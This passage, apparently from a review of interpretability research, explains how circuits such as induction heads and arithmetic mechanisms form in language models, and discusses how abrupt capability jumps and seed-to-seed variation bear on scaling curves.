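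The delay also depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues raised the modulus from 113 to 401 and kept the share of training pairs at 30%, the network had about 48,000 training pairs and generalized straight away. Their transformer for ordinary five-digit addition grokked when trained on only 700 examples. With an endless supply of fresh examples, its test loss never lagged behind its training loss, but the loss still fell in small, abrupt drops as the network learned each of the six output tokens. Language models mostly see new text throughout training, so these drops are probably a closer comparison than grokking.

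### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

An attention head moves information by matching. At each position in the text it computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier position, and copies information from the positions where the two match best. Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley" in a story and has now reached "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token. An induction circuit predicts "Dursley" in three steps:

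1. A head in an earlier layer always attends to the previous token. At "Dursley", it copies in the information that the token before was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query for "Mrs". It compares this with the records of preceding tokens instead of the tokens themselves, so the best match is at "Dursley" and not at the first "Mrs".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

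A single ordinary layer can't do this because the match between two positions depends only on what those positions contain. Before the first step, the position of "Dursley" contains nothing about "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on a sequence of random tokens that repeats in the same order. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's probability. Because the sequence is random, memorized facts about language do not help. Copying what came next before can also make predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, once models had these heads, they predicted repeated names better but the first "Mrs Potter" worse, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

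In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' results, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced the two heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the first head's contribution to the loss. A simple rule that attended to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. The three steps therefore describe the core of an induction head's behavior but leave out a good part of it.

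### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a passage, which shows how much the model gains from the text in between. Early in training the gain was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability (as a geometric mean) at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was 1 or 2% of the way through training.

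The final gain was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage arises within the first ten tokens.

It is less certain how abrupt the change is in large models. Each small model had 200 checkpoints at equal intervals, but each large one had only 14 or 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so the large models could have changed steadily across it or all at once.

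Tests on the 34 models provide six lines of evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, but some are much stronger than others. The heads form at the same time as the improvement at every model size with more than one layer, but this is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues got stronger evidence by modifying one- and two-layer models so that each key could include information from the previous token, which makes the first head in the circuit unnecessary. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, where it otherwise never develops to any extent, and appeared earlier in two-layer models.

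The most direct causal evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who removed heads one at a time in more than 50,000 tests. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads. They didn't remove heads in the large models because it would have taken too much compute. They also traced the mechanism through the weights, but only in small attention-only models.

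"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes two heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens but also did more abstract things. One helped to translate between English, French and German. The other matched lines of text that followed the same template, putting about 65% of its attention in the right places. The paper also argues by analogy that the mechanism is probably the same in small and large models, because all the measurements look alike in both.

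Olsson and colleagues summarized the strength of the evidence as follows. MLPs are the layers of ordinary neurons found in all full-scale language models.

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

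Larger models have more heads, and other circuits that need two cooperating heads might form in the same period of training. If so, induction heads could account for only part of the improvement, even though the timing would look the same. Yin and Steinhardt gave this concern some support in 2025, when they reported that a different group of heads is mainly responsible for a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. That ability is narrower than the one Olsson and colleagues measured, so both results can be right.

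### Why the change is abrupt

Nanda and colleagues speculate that circuits may form abruptly because their parts depend on each other. The previous-token head helps with copying only if a later head uses the information it records, and the later head can find the right place only if that information exists. As a result, training strengthens both heads very little at first. Once weak versions of both happen to work together, improving one makes the other more useful, and progress speeds up. This explanation fits the result from the modified architecture, where making the first head unnecessary made the change happen earlier.

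A simpler method that partly works can also delay a circuit's formation. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random sequences in which each symbol's probability depended on the one before. The models began by treating all symbols as equally likely, then learned to predict the symbols that were common in the current sequence, and only later switched rapidly to using the preceding symbol, as an induction head does. The evidence suggested that learning to predict common symbols delayed this last switch.

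### The same circuits at similar token counts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether other circuits also form at the same point in models of different sizes. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, each trained on 300 billion tokens and released with 154 checkpoints. They measured performance on four simple tasks in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

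In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". The circuit for this task includes induction heads, as well as name-mover heads that copy the correct name to the output. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

Most of the models acquired induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the earlier result. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the name task. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned this task fastest, while the larger models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

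The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely timings can be compared across model sizes. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per update and, after the first thousand updates, have one checkpoint every thousand updates. Timings could therefore differ between sizes by up to 2 billion tokens, about the length of the whole window in which induction heads form, without anyone noticing.

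A circuit's parts can change after it forms. In the name task, heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models used larger circuits for much the same procedure. This suggests that studying a small model may help explain a large one, at least for skills that both have.

### An equation for when induction heads appear

All the Pythia models also use the same amount of text per update, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the number of updates. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion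 parameters, for a total of 35 models. For each run, they fitted three straight segments to the best head's attention score and took the start of the steep segment as the point of emergence.

The fitted equation is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of updates before induction heads appear, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Multiplying by the number of tokens per update, B·C, gives the number of tokens:

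N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

With bigger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. For Pythia, whose batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is earlier than the 2 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues observed, partly because the equation's estimate is for the start of the rise.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this is for the same 35 models they used to fit the equation. In a fairer test, they fit the equation on 28 models and predicted the other seven, repeating this five times so that each model was held out once. The equation explained 77% to 93% of the variation in these tests. They also ran six configurations with three seeds each, one of which was part of the original fit. The table compares the equation's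 predictions with the average of the three runs.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the equation | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The equation predicts the correct order, with errors of at most 37%. It is less accurate than scaling laws for loss, but developers can use it to forecast, from settings they choose before training, when a circuit will form.

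The equation leaves out model size because it made no detectable difference (p = 0.966), but the data don't rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for a model 100 times larger runs from about 1.8 times fewer updates to about 1.8 times as many. The study included no models above 7 billion parameters.

The equation also applies only if induction heads form, which depends on the training text. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably it was followed by the same token as before. No induction heads formed if either was too low, and reliability mattered more than frequency.

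The relationship between context length and a circuit's formation time can reverse when the training task changes. Muşat and colleagues found that formation time grew with the square of the input length, but their simplified model was scored only on the last item of each sequence. A longer input therefore made the right match harder to find without giving the model more predictions to learn from. In ordinary language training, the model is scored on its prediction of every token, and longer passages contain more repetition, so longer contexts can speed up formation.

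### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss works for only one algorithm, and the prefix-matching test for only one kind of attention head. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, provides a measure called the local learning coefficient, λ, that doesn't require knowing the circuit beforehand. λ describes how tightly the data constrain a trained network's weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) defines λ using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

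In a network with two weights, let u and v be the changes from their trained values. If the loss rises by u² + v², the settings that keep the loss within ε of its trained value form a disc with area πε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so λ = 1. If the loss rises by (u + v)² instead, it doesn't change when u and v cancel. The settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and making ε 100 times smaller shrinks its area only tenfold, so λ = 1/2. The second network has two weights but is effectively as complex as a network with one. In general, a network with d weights has λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and each direction in which the loss stays constant lowers λ.

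The link to abrupt change comes from Bayesian statistics, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. With n training examples, a region of weight settings is favored if it has a low free energy, which is approximately

F = n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but a coefficient higher by 10. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 9,100, and then the preference switches to the more accurate one. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data, so the simpler one should win in the end. Actual training follows gradients from a single starting point, though, and doesn't weigh up all regions as a Bayesian calculation does. The theory gives a reason to expect switches but no timetable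 for them.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring it "extremely non-trivial" even for small models that grok. The usual estimate, set out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of nearby settings − loss of the trained network).

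A random search finds the nearby settings by following the gradient with added noise, and a penalty keeps the search close to the trained weights. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty and β, which controls how strongly the search is biased toward low loss. Repeating the estimate at each checkpoint produces a curve, and a change in the curve's direction may mark a new stage of learning.

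This has worked in small transformers. According to Ji and colleagues, by 2026 other teams had applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. GPT-3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the reward model.

Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the estimate at that scale. With the usual penalty, the search changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions, so the settings it reached were not nearby. A penalty strong enough to prevent this left an estimate that reflected little except the penalty.

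They therefore restricted the search to settings that preserved the predictions, and compared the geometry with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified independently in the billion-parameter Pythia model. For all 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints, they measured how steeply the loss rises as a component's weights change, which is the simplest part of what the coefficient captures. Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in this steepness correlated with changes in how much the prediction depended on the component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model, so the measure would be a poor guide to which circuit was forming. The model also learned to match brackets gradually, reaching only 59.5% accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how the measure would respond to a sharp transition.

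### From training time to model size

A transition during training can cause a jump between model sizes, but it doesn't always. Suppose a circuit forms after T tokens, and a developer trains every model in a family on D tokens. If T is the same at every size and smaller than D, all the finished models have the circuit, and their scores show no jump. If T falls from above D to below it as models grow, only the larger models form the circuit during training, and scores jump at the size where T equals D. In that case, the smaller models would catch up with more training. Networks below some size may also be unable to form the circuit however long they train.

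The only known size threshold for induction heads is the number of layers. In practice, a one-layer model would still fall below it even with more parameters per layer.

The larger GPT-3 models may have been better at arithmetic because they needed fewer tokens to learn it, or because the smaller ones couldn't learn it at all. The scores come from finished models, so distinguishing these explanations would require training one of the smaller models for longer, or at least following several sizes through training. Tigges and colleagues did follow several sizes, but they chose tasks that even small models could learn. Their finding that circuits form at similar token counts therefore comes from skills with no size threshold among most of the models they studied, and may not hold for skills that only large models acquire.

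## What is known about the circuits behind arithmetic in language models

GPT-3's addition scores jumped between its two largest sizes. This was a phase transition only if the larger model used a method of addition that the smaller one couldn't.

The direct way to find out how arithmetic circuits change at a capability jump is to run the same circuit analysis on two models from one family, one just below the jump and one just above it. Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-3 because OpenAI never released its weights. They have mostly studied open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters that can already add. Researchers disagree about whether these models use a single algorithm or many small tricks. The answer matters for predicting jumps because a single algorithm might appear all at once, while a collection of tricks could build up gradually.

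### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Each model represents a number by its position on a line, which rises steadily with the number, and its positions on four circles. The circles resemble those in the small network trained on modular addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, for example, 36 has the same position as 6, 16 and 26. A line combined with a circle traces out a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalized helix. Nine values specify a number's place on it, one for the line and two (a cosine and a sine) for each circle.

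A model could add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

The last row includes the word "about" because neighboring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 97. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The line separates 95 from 195, since the two numbers share the same position on every circle.

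To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher might run the model on 36 + 59 and save its activations at "36", then run it on 12 + 59 and replace the activations at "12" with the saved ones. If the output shifts toward 95, the model is using the information in those activations. In GPT-J, patching in the original activations raised the right answer's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, by up to 8.34. Patching in a reconstruction from the nine helix values raised it by up to 7.21, compared with up to 3.09 for a reconstruction from a polynomial with nine terms.

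In GPT-J, the calculation runs through the network's 28 layers in this order:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with help from a few heads, convert that helix into an answer.

About 1% of the neurons perform most of this computation. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when all the other neurons were fixed at their average values.

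There is better evidence that these models represent numbers on a helix than that they add by rotating it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two input numbers and for their sum, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that would turn the input helices into the helix for the sum. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behavior in Llama than in the other two models.

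Other groups have found similar structure. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition depended on such periodic components. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model computing sums in parallel on circles of period 2, 5 and 10 in a problem about months. Goodfire tested causality by pushing the activations along all the circles at once, at many times their natural strength, which is less realistic than patching in activations from another run.

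### Adding with many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. It argues that the models combine many narrow rules, which it calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or simply memorizing answers.

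In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron contributes only a little, but together they give the right answer the highest total score.

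For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues identified the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. An automated procedure matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to a recognizable type of rule. Accuracy was about 95% before any neurons were silenced. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

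Problems the model got wrong matched more of the rule neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons raised the right answer's score by slightly less in total.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle of period 10. A neuron that follows a wave of period 100 and activates only near the peak would respond to a range of sums, perhaps 85 to 105. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of this kind to GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted versions gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are part of the mechanism, but only one part. The two groups mainly disagree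 about whether the parts form a system that covers every sum.

### Two paths through 36 + 59

In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a more interpretable network to replace the model's MLPs, then measured how strongly each feature influenced later ones. They found two parallel paths.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The second path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person might remember that 6 + 9 = 15. Later features combine the two results to produce 95.

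The model needs both paths to reach 95, because the estimate is too rough to rule out 92 and the last digit alone would also fit 85. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5, so the model never has to carry the 1 as a separate step. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which shows that asking a model to explain itself can't replace tracing the circuit.

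These paths partly match both earlier accounts. The rough estimate and the last digit correspond to the circles of periods 100 and 10, while the remembered fact about 6 and 9 looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' narrow rules.

Carrying may still play a role in other models. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 97% of sums with one to six digits right. The probes detected carries more accurately from about layer 14 onward, and almost perfectly by layer 19. But the sum itself became readable at the same depth. Because one can work out the carries from the sum and the original numbers, the probes don't show that the model used carries to find the answer.

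### Where the periodic structure comes from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found usable periodic features in very small models as well as large ones. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the jump in arithmetic, that only large models represent numbers on circles. The researchers examined embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token, in pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. They then trained probes to recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit.

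The probe for the last digit scored 99.9 (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) on both the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 5,000 times larger. The smallest GPT-3 had about as many parameters as that GPT-2 and solved only 2% of two-digit additions. It probably also had the last digits available but lacked a reliable way to combine them or to turn the result into an answer.

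Some number features are easier to find in bigger models. The probe for remainders after division by 7 did no better than chance on GPT-2 but scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3. The two models also differ in age, training data and design, so size may not be the cause. Ordinary decimal addition doesn't require remainders after division by 7.

A periodic pattern isn't necessarily useful to the model, and Fu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Imagine placing each number on a line at the position

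A × (last digit) + B × (the remaining digits).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers 7 and 997 are at 35 and about 38, while numbers ending in 8 start at 40. Each last digit has its own stretch of the line, so a linear classifier can identify it. With B = 31, 7 and 997 are at 35 and 3,104, and numbers with every other last digit are scattered between them. The pattern that repeats every ten numbers is equally strong in both cases, but a linear classifier can use it only when B = 0.03.

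Counts of how often each number appears in text already have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. In practice, an older type of network called an LSTM developed a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet probes couldn't recover the last digit from it. So a periodic pattern in a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the model can use them for arithmetic.

To find out what makes the features usable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, changing one aspect of the training data at a time.

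| Training condition | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact in a passage | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences from other documents in place of the originals | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original overall frequencies | about 0 |

The models learned usable features partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. The optimizer, the method for updating weights during training, also mattered. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2, a different type of network, did better with AdamW.

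In models trained only on addition, whether periodic features appeared depended mainly on how the tokenizer divided numbers. For example, if each token holds up to three digits and a model adds two nine-digit numbers whose last tokens are 617 and 548, the last token of the answer is 165, with a 1 to carry. Each output token is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000, and models trained on these sums learned nearly perfect features for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers and their sum each fit in one token, nothing wraps around, and models trained on those sums learned no consistent periodic structure. Probes for these remainders stayed near chance.

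Fu and colleagues also tracked the periodic features through a 300-million-parameter model's pretraining on ordinary text. The strength of the pattern and the accuracy of the probes both rose smoothly, with no phase transition. The model was too small to do well at general mathematics, so the result doesn't show how the rest of an addition circuit forms.

Larger models also agree closely in how they represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of various sizes from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 dominant frequencies in all of their number embeddings. If a jump in arithmetic involves a new circuit, the new part is more likely to be in the later steps than in the representation of numbers.

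### Methods that change with the number of digits

A model may also use different circuits for different sums. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of digit lengths, they used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered.

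The results fell into three groups. Problems with two numbers of the same length relied on broadly similar heads, mostly in the later layers. Problems with one single-digit number relied on a different set, and the remaining problems used heads spread throughout the network. Sun and colleagues call the changes between these groups "algorithmic phase transitions", although only the problem changes, while the model's size and weights stay fixed.

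Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. They patched only attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but Kantamneni and Tegmark, as well as Nikankin and colleagues, found that MLPs do most of the arithmetic in the models they studied. Gemma-2 models also give each digit its own token, so the heads have to attend to different positions when the numbers get longer. The changes Sun and colleagues found may therefore be in how the model gathers the digits rather than in how it adds them.

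If addition depends on several circuits, testing each type of sum separately would show whether those circuits all form at the same model size.

### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Answering multiple-choice questions is another skill that appears in larger models, and researchers have traced part of its circuit in a model large enough to have the skill. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%. The researchers scored each model twice, once by the letter it preferred and once by the answer text it preferred.

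| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't connect it to the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial test that required no factual knowledge. The models just had to pick the option containing a given token, and only the largest model beat chance. This supports the suspicion that a threshold on MMLU partly marks the point where a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions. Learning the format can't be the whole explanation, because the score also doubled between the two larger models when answers were scored by their text rather than their letter.

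Lieberum and colleagues looked for components of the 70-billion-parameter model that directly raise the score of the correct letter. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. These included "correct letter" heads. If the third answer is right, earlier components pass this information to the last token of the prompt. From there, a correct letter head attends to the token that is both an answer label and third in the list, which is "C", and raises the probability of that letter.

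This explanation worked well for standard questions but only partly worked when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The heads seem to use position in a list along with other cues that nobody has fully identified.

Lieberum and colleagues analyzed the circuit only in the largest model, so they don't know whether the 7-billion-parameter model has weak correct-letter heads or none. They suspect the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is inherently hard for a neural network. If so, a smaller model might learn the circuit from more examples.

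Small networks can learn to add. When Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition, the models learned sums of up to nine digits almost perfectly, and their accuracy rose smoothly. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and it solved over 80% of new ones. GPT-3's threshold therefore reflects how much arithmetic a model of a given size learns from general text, not a minimum size for an addition circuit.

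### Gradual growth or a threshold

The best evidence for gradual growth comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 updates, from the 23,000th to the 143,000th. The final set of rules built up steadily. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their roles in the finished model provided, on average, 79% of the benefit from all the rule neurons. Silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced.

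But they started at update 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well. By then the model had been trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly a sixth of its training text. The steady growth they observed therefore came after the model had learned to add, and their data don't cover the period when that ability first appeared.

The score can rise sharply even if the rules build up gradually. Suppose the odds of the right answer start at 1 to 1,000, and each relevant neuron multiplies them by about 1.1 (strictly, it adds 0.1 to their natural logarithm). The probability of the right answer is 2% with 30 neurons, 29% with 60 and 89% with 90. A model that gained these neurons at a constant rate would therefore make most of its improvement with the second and third groups of 30.

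A single algorithm can also improve gradually. Suppose every model in a family adds by rotation, but smaller ones do it less precisely. To get the last digit of a two-digit sum right, the angle on the circle of period 10 has to be within 18° of the correct value. The tens digit requires the same precision on the circle of period 100, because candidates with the same last digit are 36° apart there. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 36°, about 15% of answers are right. Halving the errors raises this to 47%, and halving them again raises it to 91%. Štefánik and colleagues report that making a model's number representations more precisely wave-like can reduce its arithmetic errors, so such imprecision may well matter in real models.

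A single algorithm and a set of many narrow rules can therefore both produce a slow start followed by a steep rise in the score. This means a jump in the score isn't evidence for a single algorithm, and finding many narrow rules in a finished model doesn't prove that the model learned arithmetic gradually.

Comparing circuits on either side of the jump would be more informative. The researchers would first identify the steps in the larger model: representing the numbers, bringing them together, producing the sum and turning it into an answer. They would then look for each step in the smaller model. The possible results include:

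| What the smaller model contains | What happened at the jump |
|---|---|
| All the steps, with weaker effects on the answer | The score jumped, but the method stayed the same |
| The numbers in the right place, but no representation of their sum | The larger model gained a missing step |
| Different components that produce rough or unreliable answers | The larger model switched methods |

The second and third results would support a phase transition, especially if tests of models at closely spaced sizes showed that the change happens within a narrow size range.

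Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, ran their patching tests on problems that the model already solved. In a model that gets only 2% of sums right, this would leave few examples, and some of those might be lucky guesses. Researchers should instead measure how each component affects the probability of the right answer on every sum, including those the model gets wrong.

The Pythia models are a good place to try this because the 6.9-billion-parameter version can add. Applying the helix test to the smaller versions would show what changes with size, and applying it to checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from before update 23,000 would cover the period when that model learned to add.

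## Why some training runs gain an ability and others of the same size do not

Comparing the circuits of a smaller and a larger model is informative only if each model is typical of its size. Researchers usually can't tell whether it is, because most scaling curves use one training run per size. The random seed sets a run's initial weights and the order of its training text, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. GPT-3's arithmetic scores came from one model at each of eight sizes, so they can't show whether a second 13-billion-parameter run would also have solved 8.4% of the three-digit sums.

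Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to published models in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They call it "wasteful" to train every model several times and recommend using the compute to train more sizes instead, although they found that changing the random seed can change the loss by up to 4%. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) likewise used one model for each combination of size and data, all trained with seed 42.

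This does little harm if runs of the same size give similar results, as they often do for loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five 300-million-parameter models with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.008. Average benchmark scores can also vary little, as in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), where three ordinary 3-billion-parameter runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points. But the eight 1.3-billion-parameter runs in *Physics of Language Models* (2025) differed widely in benchmark accuracy, and even runs trained on the same text in the same order differed substantially.

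Runs with the same average score can also get different questions right. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss had spiked during training. But on individual questions, agreement between runs was only about halfway between chance and perfect. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, this means two runs picked the same answer about 62% of the time.

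### Two groups of runs on long addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how models of the same size differ across random seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the ones digit, and labels in the text marked which digits belonged together. The researchers varied the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer and, separately, the depth from 1 to 12 layers, training 200 models with different seeds at each setting.

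At many model sizes, the training runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. The models had the same design and the same kind of training data, and only chance determined which group a run fell into.

The shape of a scaling curve therefore depended on the random seed. In a companion task, models learned to count from one number to another, with up to 30 numbers in a sequence during training and 60 in the test. When Zhao and colleagues drew a separate curve for each of 250 seeds, the curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly, while the curve for seed 205 climbed in a nearly straight line. The starting weights a seed produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces for a large one, so each point on the curve is in effect a fresh random draw. A jump appears when a model from the low-scoring group is followed, at the next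 size up, by one from the high-scoring group.

If the exact-match score had created the two groups, a continuous score, with no cutoff between right and wrong, should merge them. Zhao and colleagues rescored the runs by taking the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaging these values over all the test sums. They didn't average the loss over tokens because errors were so rare that the average would hide them. The runs still formed two groups under the new score.

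### What one run per size would report

Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some test and a failed run scores 5%. Suppose also that a run's chance of success is 10%, 40%, 60% and 95% at four increasing model sizes.

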